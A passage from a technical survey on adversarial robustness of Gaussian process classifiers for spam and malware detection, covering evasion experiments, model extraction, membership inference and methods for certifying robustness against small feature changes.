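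To test evasion, Grosse and colleagues crafted adversarial examples on neural networks, linear SVMs and a substitute GP, then tested them on the GPs with short and long lengthscales. The attacks included the fast gradient sign method, attacks that change one feature at a time, and the Carlini–Wagner attacks. The results cover Hidost and Spambase, along with banknotes, handwritten digits and house numbers, but not Drebin.

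The researchers expected the long lengthscale to do better, because a flatter score needs a larger change to cross zero. It did against highly optimised attacks such as Carlini–Wagner L2, but the short lengthscale did better against one-step attacks with large steps. The preprint's text and plot caption contradict each other about which lengthscale a positive value favours, but the conclusion of the 2021 version confirms the results given here.

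Grosse and colleagues illustrate the reason with an artificial two-feature dataset. With the long lengthscale, the GP gives confident labels in regions without any training data, so a large step that overshoots the target class still produces the wrong label. The message at −1 in the table above is an example. With the short lengthscale, the GP is uncertain in those regions, but its decision boundary is irregular, and a careful search can find a place where a small change crosses it.

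Abstention made no difference to evasion with the long lengthscale, because the GP's mean almost never reached zero. With the short lengthscale, abstention helped or had no effect, except in two cases on Hidost where the default label happened to be the larger class, so the GP without abstention was right by luck. As in the 2017 experiments, none of the attacks was adaptive.

### Why narrow kernels seemed to protect support vector machines

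A study of SVMs found more favourable results for short lengthscales on spam. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, trained SVMs with an RBF kernel on 3,000 Spambase emails and tested them on the other 1,601. The kernel's width parameter γ corresponds to a lengthscale of 1/√(2γ). The attack followed the slope of the SVM's score for up to 30 steps and succeeded if the label changed.

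| γ | Equivalent lengthscale | Accuracy without attack | Spam relabelled legitimate | Legitimate relabelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.58 | 91.3% | 41.8% | 61.7% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 92.9% | 41.0% | 54.6% |
| 5 | 0.32 | 92.9% | 39.8% | 54.2% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 92.9% | 38.8% | 48.6% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 92.6% | 34.6% | 39.9% |
| 50 | 0.10 | 92.1% | 18.8% | 31.4% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 91.4% | 13.3% | 9.9% |

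Narrowing the SVM's kernel cut the attack success rate for spam from 41.8% to 13.3% with almost no change in accuracy. Most of the improvement came at lengthscales of 0.1 or less. Grosse and colleagues' short lengthscale for Spambase was 0.3, where the SVM had gained very little robustness. If the two groups scaled the features the same way, the GP experiments did not cover the range where the SVM became hard to attack.

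But the SVM became hard to attack mainly because this attack follows the slope of the score, and a narrow kernel makes the score nearly flat between the two classes. Sometimes the slope even points away from the boundary, and an altered message can become less like spam without becoming more like legitimate mail. Han and Rubinstein say they are not suggesting that a larger γ makes a model robust, and they note that the Spambase model may have started to overfit.

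The attack's success was predictable from the distances between *support vectors*, the training examples that determine an SVM's boundary. The attack did worse when a smaller share of support vectors had one of the opposite class within about 2.8 lengthscales. On Spambase, that share fell from 100% with the widest kernel to about 42% with the narrowest. The simple classifier also requires well-separated examples, but here the separation impedes one search method without making the labels correct.

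A better attack removed the protection that a narrow kernel gave an SVM on MNIST digits. Han and Rubinstein followed the slope of the ratio between the two highest of the ten class scores, instead of the slope of the top score alone, and the success rate rose from about 24% to 100%. On a second set of digits it rose only from 38.2% to 71.2%, because the second-highest score was negative. The method cannot work with two classes, where one score is always the negative of the other and the ratio never changes, so it can't be used to test the Spambase result.

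An attacker can get around a flat score in other ways. To solve this problem, Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulls a file towards known benign files. An attacker can also craft the example on another model whose score isn't flat, as Grosse and colleagues did. This may explain why optimised attacks did well against their short-lengthscale GPs while Han and Rubinstein's attack got stuck.

### What the lengthscale reveals to other attackers

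The lengthscale also affects how much an attacker can learn about the model by querying it. In *model extraction*, the attacker tries to recover the model's settings. Grosse and colleagues did this by training their own GPs with a range of lengthscales and finding the one whose outputs best matched the target's. This recovered the lengthscale when they had all of the target's training data. With only half of the data, they could still estimate a long lengthscale fairly easily, with an error of about 8% (for example, 2.16 instead of 2 on the banknote data), but their estimates of a short one were mostly poor. On Spambase, when the lengthscale was long, every guess matched equally well, so the attack revealed nothing.

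*Membership inference* is an attempt to find out whether an example was in the training data. For a personal spam filter, this could reveal private correspondence. A short lengthscale generally makes membership inference easier, because each example affects only predictions near it. In the one-feature filter, the variance is zero at a training message. At a distance of 0.2 from the legitimate message, it is 0.47 with a lengthscale of 0.25 but only 0.01 with a lengthscale of 1, so the training message stands out much more with the short lengthscale. An evader could use the same information to find a legitimate message to imitate.

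Grosse and colleagues tested a strong attacker who knew whether a large share of the examples had been in the training data. A short lengthscale leaked more membership information than a long one on several image datasets, but less on the malware datasets Hidost and Drebin. Using a GP with inducing points instead of the full GP made the attack little better than guessing on both malware datasets, except on Hidost with the short lengthscale. On Spambase, the attack failed with either lengthscale.

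## What can be proved about small changes to one message or file?

When an attack fails to evade a filter, a better attack might still succeed. A proof can rule out every attack, but only within a limited set of changes. Blaas and colleagues developed such a method for GP classifiers. It takes one message and a region of allowed changes around it, and computes bounds on the lowest and highest class probabilities the classifier gives in that region. If the spam probability stays above one half throughout, no change within the region evades the classifier, even if the attacker knows everything about the model.

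### Safety and robustness

In the experiments, the region T is a box in which each feature can rise or fall by up to γ, so γ limits the L-infinity size of the change. The lowest and highest spam probabilities in T are π_min and π_max. Blaas and colleagues call the verdict on a message x* *locally safe* if the most probable class is the same at every point in T. For a message classified as spam, this means that π_min is above one half. They call the verdict *locally robust* for a chosen δ if the probability at every point in T is within δ of the probability at x*.

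Neither property implies the other. If a spam probability of 0.99 can fall to 0.60 but no further, the verdict is safe but not robust for δ = 0.1. If a probability of 0.52 can fall to 0.48, the verdict is robust for δ = 0.1 but not safe, because an attacker can evade the filter.

### Bounding the probability

No general method finds the exact minimum of a function as irregular as the spam probability, so Blaas and colleagues calculate bounds on the minimum. They start with the latent mean, which is the weighted sum of kernels. Each RBF kernel depends on the input only through its squared distance from one example, and the kernel's value falls along a convex curve as that distance grows. A tangent therefore bounds the curve from below, and a straight line between two points on the curve bounds it from above between those points.

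To get a lower bound on the mean, the method replaces each kernel with a tangent if its weight is positive and with the upper line if its weight is negative. The resulting function is never above the true mean, and the method can find its minimum over the box exactly, one feature at a time. Swapping the lines gives an upper bound.

The latent variance is harder to bound. Finding an upper bound means solving a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can do. Finding the exact lower bound is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Blaas and colleagues instead use a looser lower bound, which requires solving 2N + 1 linear optimisation problems for N training examples. With the 1,000 examples in their experiments, that is 2,001 problems for every region the method examines.

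With the probit link, these bounds on the mean and variance give bounds on the probability Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)). A larger variance moves this probability towards one half. The lower bound therefore uses the lowest mean, with the highest variance if that mean is positive and the lowest variance if it is negative.

Suppose the mean lies between 0.5 and 1.2 in the region, and the variance between 0.1 and 0.5. Then

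lowest spam probability ≥ Φ(0.5 / √1.5) = 0.66

highest spam probability ≤ Φ(1.2 / √1.1) = 0.87

and no evasion exists in the region. If the lower bound on the mean is −0.2 instead, the lower bound on the probability is Φ(−0.2 / √1.1) = 0.42. This doesn't prove that an evasion exists, because the bound on the mean may be too pessimistic. The region needs a closer look.

If a filter labels a message spam when the predicted probability is above one half, the label depends only on the sign of the mean, so proving safety doesn't require the computationally intensive bounds on the variance. Those bounds are needed to calculate the range of probabilities, or when a cautious filter blocks a message only above a higher threshold, such as 0.9.

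### Splitting the region

When the bounds are inconclusive, the method splits the region in two and calculates new bounds for each part. These bounds are tighter because their error shrinks with the size of the region. The method also evaluates the classifier at points in each part. If one of these has a spam probability below one half, the method has found an evasion. It keeps splitting the part with the lowest bound until the bracket around π_min is narrower than a chosen tolerance ε. This procedure is called *branch and bound*.

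In the one-feature filter, for example, a spammer might be able to move a message at 2 by up to 1 in either direction. A simpler bound than the one above is enough here. For each interval, it combines the lowest value of the spam example's kernel with the highest value of the legitimate example's kernel.

| Interval | Lower bound on the latent mean | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | −1.20 | Split |
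| 1 to 2 | 0.00 | Split |
| 2 to 3 | 0.00 | Split |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.70 | Always spam |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.72 | Always spam |
| 2 to 2.5 | 0.48 | Always spam |
| 2.5 to 3 | 0.23 | Always spam |

After three splits, the bounds prove that no move of up to 1 evades the filter. The true minimum of the mean over that range is 0.32, at 3, so the first bound of −1.20 was far too low. The message is safe for any move of less than 1.5, since the mean reaches zero at 0.5.

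Blaas and colleagues prove that the procedure always finishes if the latent mean and variance change at a limited rate within T. For any tolerance ε > 0, there is a side length r such that the upper and lower bounds differ by at most ε in every part with sides shorter than r. A finite number of splits is therefore enough, although the number may be very large. The bounds are valid at every stage, so an operator can stop early and accept a wider bracket. For any given tolerance, some cases close to one half can remain undecided. For example, if the true minimum is 0.505 and ε is 0.02, the final bracket may still include one half.

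For other link functions, the 2020 method divides the range of possible scores into intervals and adds up a bound for each. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, the extended version from 2021, shows that the simpler rule for the probit also works for the logistic function. It also covers regression, sparse GPs and most common kernels.

### Attacks that GPFGS missed

Blaas and colleagues trained GPs on Spambase, on artificial data with two features, and on MNIST images of threes and eights. They gradually widened the box around individual test inputs and compared the results (tolerance 0.02) with those of GPFGS, the one-step attack that follows the slope of the latent mean.

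They show results for an artificial input, an email and two images. Their method found adversarial examples near all four, but GPFGS succeeded only on the email. The attacker could change 10 pixels in one image and only 3 in the other. GPFGS failed on both images even when γ was 1, the full range of a pixel.

At the artificial input, the slope pointed away from the decision boundary, as it does for the message at 2 in the one-feature filter. Testing with GPFGS would make this message look safe at every γ, although moving it slightly more than 1.5 to the left evades the filter. The extended version adds a picture of a shirt on which GPFGS did change the label but underestimated how far the probability could fall.

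GPFGS is a weak attack because it takes only one step. These failures are good evidence against using it to measure robustness, but they don't show that stronger attacks would miss the same examples.

For spam, the evidence on GPFGS is mixed. Blaas and colleagues attribute its success on the email to the classifier being nearly linear around that email. When they measured each feature's influence across 50 test emails, a method based on local linear approximations gave much the same results as their bounds. The slope may therefore be a fair guide to how this filter responds to small changes. On the full set of Spambase features, however, GPFGS did much less damage to Grosse and colleagues' GP than emails crafted on a neural network did.

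The filter in these tests used only 11 of the 57 Spambase features, including the frequency of the word "free", the share of dollar signs and the total number of capital letters. The researchers repeatedly discarded the least useful features until accuracy began to fall, and the GP still reached about 93%. They then let all 11 features vary at once. Changing the other 46 doesn't help an attacker, because this filter ignores them. The guarantees don't apply to a GP that uses all 57 features.

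### Why expectation propagation looked more robust

Blaas and colleagues also compared classifiers by the width of the probability range, π_max − π_min, at 50 test inputs per dataset. They consider a classifier more robust if this range is narrower. On the artificial data and the digits, EP was about five times as robust as the Laplace approximation. The difference was smallest on Spambase.

They suggest that a more accurate posterior makes the classifier more robust. As a check, they measured how far each approximation was from HMC sampling, which they treated as the reference.

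| Dataset | Laplace: distance from HMC | EP: distance from HMC | Robustness of EP relative to Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, two features | 1.04 | 0.14 | About 5 times |
| Threes and eights | 0.52 | 0.32 | About 5 times |
| Spambase, 11 features | 0.35 | 0.32 | Smallest difference |

The two approximations were almost equally accurate on Spambase, which fits the explanation. But there were only three datasets, and the relationship is loose. Laplace's error was more than seven times EP's on the artificial data and only 1.6 times EP's on the digits, yet the difference in robustness was about the same on both.

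The choice of measure may also favour EP. Kuss and Rasmussen found that Laplace underestimates the size of the scores, and the probit is flatter for large scores than for moderate ones. Suppose the variance is negligible and an attack reduces a score from 1.5 to 1. The spam probability then falls by 0.09. If every score were twice as large, the same attack would reduce the score from 3 to 2 and the probability by only 0.02. The second classifier would look more than four times as robust, although both have the same decision boundary and an attacker would need the same change to evade either. Counting how many of the 50 inputs were locally safe would be a better guide for a spam filter.

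Robustness also improved as the researchers increased the number of rounds spent optimising the kernel's settings from 10 to 40 and then 100. They contrast this with neural networks, where training for accuracy can reduce robustness, and suggest that optimising for longer calibrates the latent mean and variance better. The extra optimisation also changes the lengthscale, so a flatter latent mean could be part of the reason.

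The extended version also tested sparse GPs with 250 to 7,500 training images and 100 to 500 inducing points. With two of the three sparse methods, more training data generally made the classifier more robust, although one of the two became numerically unstable above 2,500 images. With the third, more training data slightly reduced robustness on the digits and left it about the same on pictures of clothing. The number of inducing points made little difference. The test did not include Spambase.

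### Guarantees with a probability attached

An earlier method treats the GP as a distribution over scoring functions. In *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018) ask how likely a function drawn from the trained GP is to fall by more than δ somewhere in the region. Low uncertainty at each point does not guarantee that this probability is low. In their example, a random score has an 85% chance of being within a safe limit at each of ten independent inputs, but only a 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, chance of being within it at all ten.

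For a region with infinitely many points, they use two results from the theory of Gaussian processes, the Borell–TIS inequality and Dudley's entropy integral, to show that

P(score falls by more than δ somewhere in T) ≤ exp(−η² / 2ξ)

Here η is δ minus the largest fall in the latent mean, minus an allowance for random fluctuations. It must be positive. ξ is the largest variance of the difference between the score at x* and the score elsewhere in T. If δ is 1, the mean falls by at most 0.2, the allowance is 0.2 and ξ is 0.05, then η is 0.6 and the probability is at most 2.7%.

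Blaas and colleagues instead bound the averaged probability that the classifier uses, and their guarantee holds with certainty. This result is more useful for a filter. They also point out that the earlier bound doesn't apply directly to classification, because the exact posterior there is not normal. Cardelli and colleagues tested their bound on digits by treating the labels as numbers to predict.

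They also examined variance as a warning sign. For three images of digits, they allowed changes to one patch of pixels and divided the highest variance those changes could produce by the variance at the original image. This ratio rose as the training set grew from 100 to 2,000 images, which suggests that more data makes unusual changes easier to notice. It fell quickly when they switched to kernels that correspond to deeper neural networks. But the ratio describes the most conspicuous change an attacker could make, and an attacker looking for an HCLU example would choose a point where the variance is low.

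A better guarantee for a filter with a variance check would cover both the label and the variance. For classifiers that average their answers over noisy copies of an input, *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) certifies that the classifier either keeps its label or reports uncertainty above a set limit. The bounds from Blaas and colleagues could support a similar test for GPs. A part of the region around a spam message would pass if the latent mean stayed positive throughout it or the lowest possible variance there exceeded the limit. Nobody seems to have tried this on spam or malware.

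*Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples* (Maeshima and Otsuka, 2024) gives a bound on an attack's chance of success that does not require searching a region. The classifier draws a random score from the GP and labels the input by the score's sign. The bound depends only on the kernel, the size of the change, and the similarity between the original training example and the nearest one with the opposite label. It is simple to calculate, but it assumes that the other training examples have little effect on the score. Maeshima and Otsuka set that effect to zero in their tests on photographs, and the actual probability of success sometimes exceeded the bound. The result is therefore more useful for comparing kernels than for certifying a particular message.

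### The cost of more features

In the worst case, the computation that branch and bound needs grows exponentially with the number of features the attacker can change. Halving every side of the box once produces 2,048 parts if there are 11 features and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ if there are 57. The method usually avoids examining most of them, because it stops splitting a part once the bounds are tight enough.

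Blaas and colleagues timed the method on 50 digit images, using a laptop and a tolerance of 0.025. When each pixel could change by up to 0.25, the average time was under 5 seconds for a few pixels but rose to almost 250 seconds for more than seven. When each pixel could change by only 0.125, even ten pixels took a few seconds. The time therefore depends on the size of the allowed change as well as the number of features. At 250 seconds per message, a computer could check about 350 messages a day.

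Verifying neural networks is also computationally demanding, and *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that it is NP-hard in general. For GPs, the extended version suggests using sparse models to avoid some of the computation, since the bounds then involve only the inducing points.

No faster method designed for GP classifiers seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *An Efficient Spatial Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for Global Optimization* (Tang, Kudva and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with an algorithm that finds the minimum of a GP's mean. In each part of the region, the algorithm calculates tight bounds only for the training examples that could noticeably affect the mean there, and uses a quick formula for the rest.

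On a chemistry problem with 78 examples and four variables, the new algorithm took 15 seconds of computing time on 16 cores and examined 110 regions. SCIP, a general-purpose solver, took 107 seconds and examined 66,222. On a 3D-printing problem with 100 examples and four variables, the new algorithm took 1,074 seconds and SCIP took 1,735. On artificial problems with six variables, the new algorithm solved nearly all cases with up to 500 examples within ten minutes, and most of those with 600.

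Tang and colleagues work on regression and leave the variance to future research. Their algorithm could still be useful for a two-class filter, because the sign of the mean decides the label and the approximate latent mean has the same form as in regression. A certifier could also stop once the lower bound rose above zero, without finding the exact minimum. But four to six variables are far fewer than the 57 in Spambase, so the algorithm would probably not make the full filter easy to certify.

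*Global Optimization of Gaussian Process Acquisition Functions Using a Piecewise-Linear Kernel Approximation* (2024) handles the mean and variance together by approximating the kernel with straight segments. The result is optimal for the simplified model, so a certificate for the original GP would also have to account for the approximation error.

### What the box means for real messages and files

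The boxes in the Spambase comparison were small. The researchers rescaled each feature by its standard deviation, and the extended version used γ = 0.1. According to the dataset's documentation, the standard deviation is about 0.83 percentage points for the frequency of "free" and 606 for the total number of capital letters. The box therefore allows changes of about 0.08 points and 61 letters. Adding "free" once to a 200-word email takes it outside the box, and the good-word attacks would move it much further.

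The box also contains feature vectors that no email could have, so the method may find an "evasion" that no spammer could send. A proof of safety still holds, because it covers every real email in the box.

Each certificate covers one message, so results for 50 test emails guarantee nothing about the next email to arrive. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) raises the same problem for neural networks. It also reports errors in the design and code of earlier certifiers, which can make the certificates they produce wrong.

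A filter also receives only the altered message, not the original. It can still use a certificate, because the box is symmetrical. If a spammer changed each feature by at most γ, the original lies in the box around the altered message. If a certificate shows that everything in this box is labelled "legitimate", the original would have got through too. An operator could send messages without a certificate to another check. Changing each feature by up to γ could then never get a message past both the filter and the check if the filter would have labelled the original as spam. Spam that the filter misclassified before any change would still get through.

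Boxes are poorly suited to binary malware features. If γ is less than 1, the box around a PDF's feature vector contains no other possible vector, so the guarantee covers no real change to those features. If γ is 1 and every feature can vary, the box covers all 2¹²²³ combinations, including those of known benign files, so no classifier that recognises both classes can be proved safe.

If only ten chosen features can switch between 0 and 1, there are just 1,024 possible vectors, and a computer could run the classifier on each of them. The continuous method would do unnecessary work on fractional values, and might report an evasion at a point that no file can produce. But an attacker can choose which ten features to change, and with 1,223 features there are about 2 × 10²⁴ choices, far too many to check one at a time.

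## How many features must an attacker change to turn a confident verdict around?

Smith and colleagues calculate how far each feature can move the latent mean on its own, whatever values the others have, so they don't have to check combinations of features one at a time. Adding up the largest of these amounts gives the *adversarial bound*, a minimum number of features that an attacker must change. This bound holds for every possible input, while each guarantee from Blaas and colleagues covers only inputs near one message. On Spambase, however, the minimum was a single feature, which offers no protection.

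### From one confident verdict to the opposite one

The bound concerns *confident misclassification*, in which the classifier is confident in its original label and, after the attack, equally confident in the wrong one. Smith and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. The car should stop if its classifier has only 55% confidence that a traffic light is green, so the attack to worry about is one that moves the classifier from 99% confidence in red to 99% confidence in green.

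Counting the changed features (L0) is meant to reflect what a real attacker can control. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, add that counting suits tabular data whose features differ in type or scale, such as Spambase. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, argue that security classifiers need guarantees for all inputs. Malware changes over time, so a robustness rate measured on today's test files may not hold for next year's.

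Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds a constant, and converts the resulting score into a probability with the logistic function. A probability of 95% corresponds to a score of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and 5% corresponds to −2.94. To lower the probability from 95% to 5%, an attacker must therefore change enough features to reduce the score by 5.89.

Suppose a filter has four features between 0 and 1, with weights of 4, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Changing a feature moves the score by at most its weight. The two largest weights add up to 5.5 and the three largest to 6.5, so the attacker must change at least three features. If the constant is −3.25, three are enough, because raising the three features with the largest weights from 0 to 1 takes the score from −3.25 to 3.25 and the probability from 3.7% to 96.3%.

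Smith and colleagues give the distance from 5% to 95% as 2.94, but that is the distance from 50% to 95%. The correct figure is 5.89. In their 2019 preprint, they also use 2.94 for a logistic regression that separates threes from fives. Its two largest weights are 1.26 and 1.14, and they conclude that an attacker must change at least three pixels. With the correct distance, the attacker must change at least six, because five pixels can contribute at most 1.26 + 4 × 1.14 = 5.82. The error does not affect the GP results, which use different thresholds.

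Fixed probabilities make poor thresholds because a designer can get a strong bound just by making the classifier less confident. If every weight in the four-feature filter were halved, the score could move by at most 3.5. No attack could then move a message from 5% to 95%, although the filter would still rank messages in the same order. Smith and colleagues therefore set the thresholds at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training examples' scores. If these were 5.8 apart in the original filter, they would be 2.9 apart in the halved one, and the attacker would need to change three features in either case.

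This correction leaves out most of the spam, because about 39% of Spambase emails are spam and the top 5% of scores can include only about an eighth of them. The rest start closer to the boundary, and a spammer only has to cross it, not reach the most confidently legitimate 5%. A score can also count as "confident" when the classifier is nearly undecided. On one artificial dataset, the thresholds were 0.321 apart. If they lay evenly on either side of zero, the logistic function would put them at about 46% and 54%.

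However, the percentiles are only for comparing classifiers. The limits on how far each feature can move the mean don't depend on them, so an operator can use any two thresholds instead.

### Bounding the effect of one feature

In a GP classifier, the latent mean is a weighted sum of kernels, so the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of all the others. The method therefore searches for the largest rise in the mean that changing feature j can cause from any starting point.

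The RBF kernel makes this manageable because it splits into a product. One factor depends only on feature j, and the other, written k₋ⱼ here, depends on the remaining features:

k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)² / 2ℓ²) · k₋ⱼ(x, xᵢ)

Moving feature j changes only the first factor. For each training example i, let βᵢ be the largest increase that such a move can produce in that factor times the example's weight αᵢ. Then

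largest rise from feature j ≤ max Σᵢ βᵢ · k₋ⱼ(x, xᵢ)

where the maximum is over all values of the other features. A second run with the signs of the training values reversed covers moves in the opposite direction.

This first bound can be far too high because it adds up the largest rise each training example could cause, even if those rises require different start and end points for the move. For example, a filter might have one feature, a lengthscale of 0.1, and two training examples, at 0.2 and 0.8, each with a weight of 1. Each example can add about 1 to the mean, so the bound is 2. But a message can't be close to both examples at once, and the true maximum rise is 0.98.

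Smith and colleagues cut the range of feature j into slices and treat each route separately, according to the slices where it starts and ends. With a single cut at 0.5, a move from the left slice to the right one can gain almost nothing from the example at 0.2, because it takes the feature away from that example. The bounds for this route and the others all fall to about 1.0. With S slices, there are S(S + 1)/2 runs of neighbouring slices to check, or 5,050 for 100 slices. To save time, the method starts with a few slices and uses more only for the features with the largest bounds.

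Along some routes an example's contribution has to fall, which gives it a negative weight βᵢ. The method pairs each negative kernel with a nearby positive one and replaces both with a single positive kernel, centred at the peak of their sum and with the same height as that peak. With a lengthscale of 1, for example, a kernel of height 1 at position 0 and one of height −0.5 at position 1 become a kernel of height 0.74 at −0.29. Smith and colleagues prove that the replacement is never below the original sum. Ignoring the negative terms would also give a valid bound, but a looser one.

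**Searching fewer dimensions.** The remaining task is to find the highest point of a sum of positive kernels. With a few features, a computer can evaluate the sum on a grid and allow for a peak between the grid points. If the spacing is s and there are d features, the peak is at most

(largest value on the grid) / exp(−s²d / 8ℓ²)

For three features, a spacing of 0.1 and a lengthscale of 1, this adds only 0.4%. For Spambase, the grid would cover 56 features and need about 10⁵⁸ points. The method therefore uses *principal component analysis* to project the training examples onto a few directions that capture most of their variation. Projection never increases the distance between points, so each kernel's value stays the same or rises. The peak in the smaller space is at least as high as the real one, so the bound remains valid, though looser.

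### Adding up the features

Let v₁ be the largest of the bounds on single features, v₂ the next largest, and so on. If t is the distance between the thresholds, the attacker must change at least L features, where L is the smallest number for which

v₁ + v₂ + … + v_L ≥ t

The sum is valid because each bound holds from any starting point, including one the attacker has already altered. But the sum can be pessimistic, because the best starting point for changing one feature may be a poor one for changing the next.

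Slicing two features together gives a tighter bound but takes much more computation. Smith and colleagues tried this on artificial data with three features and found that changing two could move the mean by at most 3.94. The thresholds were 3.97 apart, so an attacker had to change all three. In a million random two-feature changes, the mean moved by at most 3.49.

The method ignores the latent variance, which is safe when the thresholds are probabilities on opposite sides of one half. Variance pulls a probability towards one half, so a message with a spam probability of 95% must have a latent mean of at least 2.94. Moving from 5% to 95% therefore requires a change of at least 5.89 in the mean.

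### Results on digits, credit, banknotes and spam

The table gives the proved minimum number of features an attacker must change to fool each of several GPs. Where Smith and colleagues also searched for successful changes, it gives the smallest number of features they found to be enough. A proved minimum of 1 offers no protection, because every attack changes at least one feature.

| Data | Features | GP accuracy | Proved minimum, GP | Fewest found to work, GP | Minimum, logistic regression |
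|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threes and fives | 43 | Over 80% | 3 | – | 2 |
| Zeros and ones, lengthscale 10 | 475 | 100% | 76 | – | – |
| Zeros and ones, lengthscale 4 | – | – | 3 | 5 | – |
| Artificial, three clusters | 8 | 96% | 2 | – | – |
| Credit applications, 100 training examples | 14 | – | 3 | – | 1 |
| Credit applications, four inducing points | 14 | 80% | 2 | 2 | – |
| Banknotes | 4 | – | 2 | – | 1 |
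| Spambase | 57 | Over 85% | 1 | – | 1 |

Spambase is the only dataset in the table that involves spam or malware. The GP trained on 100 emails, and its accuracy was well above the 60% it would get by labelling every email legitimate, but the proof could not rule out that changing one feature would cause a confident misclassification. Smith and colleagues suspect that the structure of some data makes protection difficult.

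The failure probably reflects a real weakness in logistic regression, because adding up weights involves no approximation. The GP may still be robust even though the proof failed, and Smith and colleagues report no attack on their spam filter that would show whether it is.

The distribution of Spambase values may be part of the reason. When features are scaled from 0 to 1, most emails lie close to zero on features such as the frequency of "remove" and the total number of capital letters, but an attacker can raise either to more than 50 times its average. A designer could cap the features at lower values, so that repeating a word beyond a certain point had no further effect. This would limit how much one feature can affect the verdict but might reduce accuracy, and the experiments did not test it.

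The count also treats features as independent, but padding an email with extra words lowers the frequencies of its other words, so one simple edit can change dozens of features. A minimum of three features would therefore not mean that the spammer had to make three edits.

The bound suits PDF features better. Each feature is 0 or 1, and both values lie within the range the bound covers, so the bound would apply to every combination of added and removed paths. But Smith and colleagues did not test the method on malware, and they describe it as suitable for hundreds of features, fewer than the 1,223 in the PDF data.

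In the digit results, the number of pixels an attacker must change varied greatly with the GP's settings. On zeros and ones, a lengthscale of 2.2 gave 90.5% accuracy and a minimum of 15 pixels, while a lengthscale of 10 gave 100% accuracy and a minimum of 76. The minimum did not rise steadily with lengthscale, falling to 44 and then rising to 58 at still longer ones. For a different GP on the same two digits, Smith and colleagues used maximum likelihood to choose a lengthscale of 4 and a prior variance of 202, and an attacker could turn its confident verdicts around by changing five pixels. Tuning a kernel to fit the data, the usual practice, therefore does not ensure a good bound, though the GPs may also have differed in other ways.

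On threes and fives, the GP was more accurate than logistic regression (over 80% against about 70%) and had the higher minimum. The gap in accuracy is less certain, because Smith and colleagues also report 84.5% accuracy for logistic regression on what seems to be the same task.

Longer lengthscales generally give better bounds, but on the banknote data the shortest lengthscale was both more accurate and more robust than the middle ones. This may be because a large change to one feature overshoots the other class, as in the earlier experiments with short lengthscales.

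### Fewer inducing points, better guarantees

The bound loosens as the number of kernels grows, because the method assumes something close to the worst case for each one. Inducing points reduce the number of kernels, but the guarantee then applies only if the operator uses the simplified classifier.

Smith and colleagues tested this on 400 credit applications, using a lengthscale of 2 and 100 slices.

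| Inducing points | Accuracy | Distance between thresholds | Most that one feature can move the mean | Most that two can | Proved minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 2.28 | 1.62 | 2.86 | 2 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.13 | 1.88 | 3.68 | 2 |
| 6 | 82% | 1.94 | 2.64 | 5.06 | 1 |
| 8 | 82% | 1.44 | 23.22 | 42.95 | 1 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.33 | 70.77 | 135.76 | 1 |

Reducing the number of inducing points from six to four lowered accuracy by two percentage points, or about four of the 200 test applications, and raised the proven minimum from one feature to two. A random search of five million pairs of inputs showed that the difference was real. With six or more inducing points, changing a single feature could reverse a confident verdict, so the minimum of one reflected a weakness in the classifier rather than a limitation of the proof. With two inducing points, the search reversed a confident verdict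 only by changing three features, so the true minimum is two or three.

Smith and colleagues suggest that extra inducing points lie closer together and make the latent mean steeper. Using fewer points to avoid this sacrificed more accuracy on threes and fives, where two inducing points gave a minimum of three changed pixels and 78% accuracy, while five gave a minimum of two and over 90% accuracy. The pattern reversed on the harder task of separating the digits 0–4 from 5–9, where the minimum rose to two pixels only with 128 inducing points, the most they tried.

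### How close the bound comes to real attacks

More slices tighten the bound, but each added slice helps less. On the credit data with four inducing points, the limit for one feature fell from 2.48 with one slice to 2.08 with six, below the threshold distance of 2.13. Using 100 slices lowered it only to 1.88 and took 335 seconds instead of 53.

On the artificial data with three clusters, the method proved that changing one feature could move the mean by at most 0.220. The thresholds were 0.321 apart, so changing one feature could not turn a confident verdict around. The bound was somewhat loose, as a brute-force search found a change of only 0.144.

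Smith and colleagues tested the bound on images of zeros and ones by adapting JSMA, an attack that changes one feature at a time. Pushing each pixel to its extreme often moved the image away from all the training data, where the classifier's mean returned to zero. So they chose the pixel with the steepest slope and searched for the value that moved the mean furthest. Among 470 confidently classified images, the successful attacks that changed the fewest pixels changed five. The bound showed that at least three changes were necessary, so the true minimum for that classifier is three, four or five.

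### Where the method stops

The adversarial bound works only for two classes. With more than two, raising one class's score doesn't always raise its probability, because the scores of other classes may rise faster. Smith and colleagues used only the Laplace approximation, and they say the bound is still quite loose and depends on several tricks. One is to use few inducing points, mostly no more than about 30, which may be too few for complex data.

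The kernel must also be *stationary* and *isotropic*, meaning that it depends only on the distance between two inputs. A designer who gives each feature its own lengthscale must rescale the features first. The method approximates kernels other than the RBF with a sum of RBF kernels. On 35-pixel digit images, the minimum number of pixels an attacker had to change was two for an RBF classifier and one for a classifier with the more jagged exponential kernel, although the second was slightly more accurate (76.5% against 74%). Maeshima and Otsuka present their bound as a generalisation to other kernels, but it measures changes by distance and does not give the number of features an attacker must change.

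A designer can also build a guarantee into the classifier during training, as Chen and colleagues did for Twitter accounts that post spam. They treated 8 of 15 features, such as the number of tweets, as cheap for a spammer to change. Others are expensive, and accounts with more followers cost more on an underground forum. Their classifier adds up the values of simple rules. A solver searches all possible inputs for a pair that breaks the guarantee, and training adjusts the rules so that the pair no longer breaks it. These steps repeat until the solver finds no such pair.

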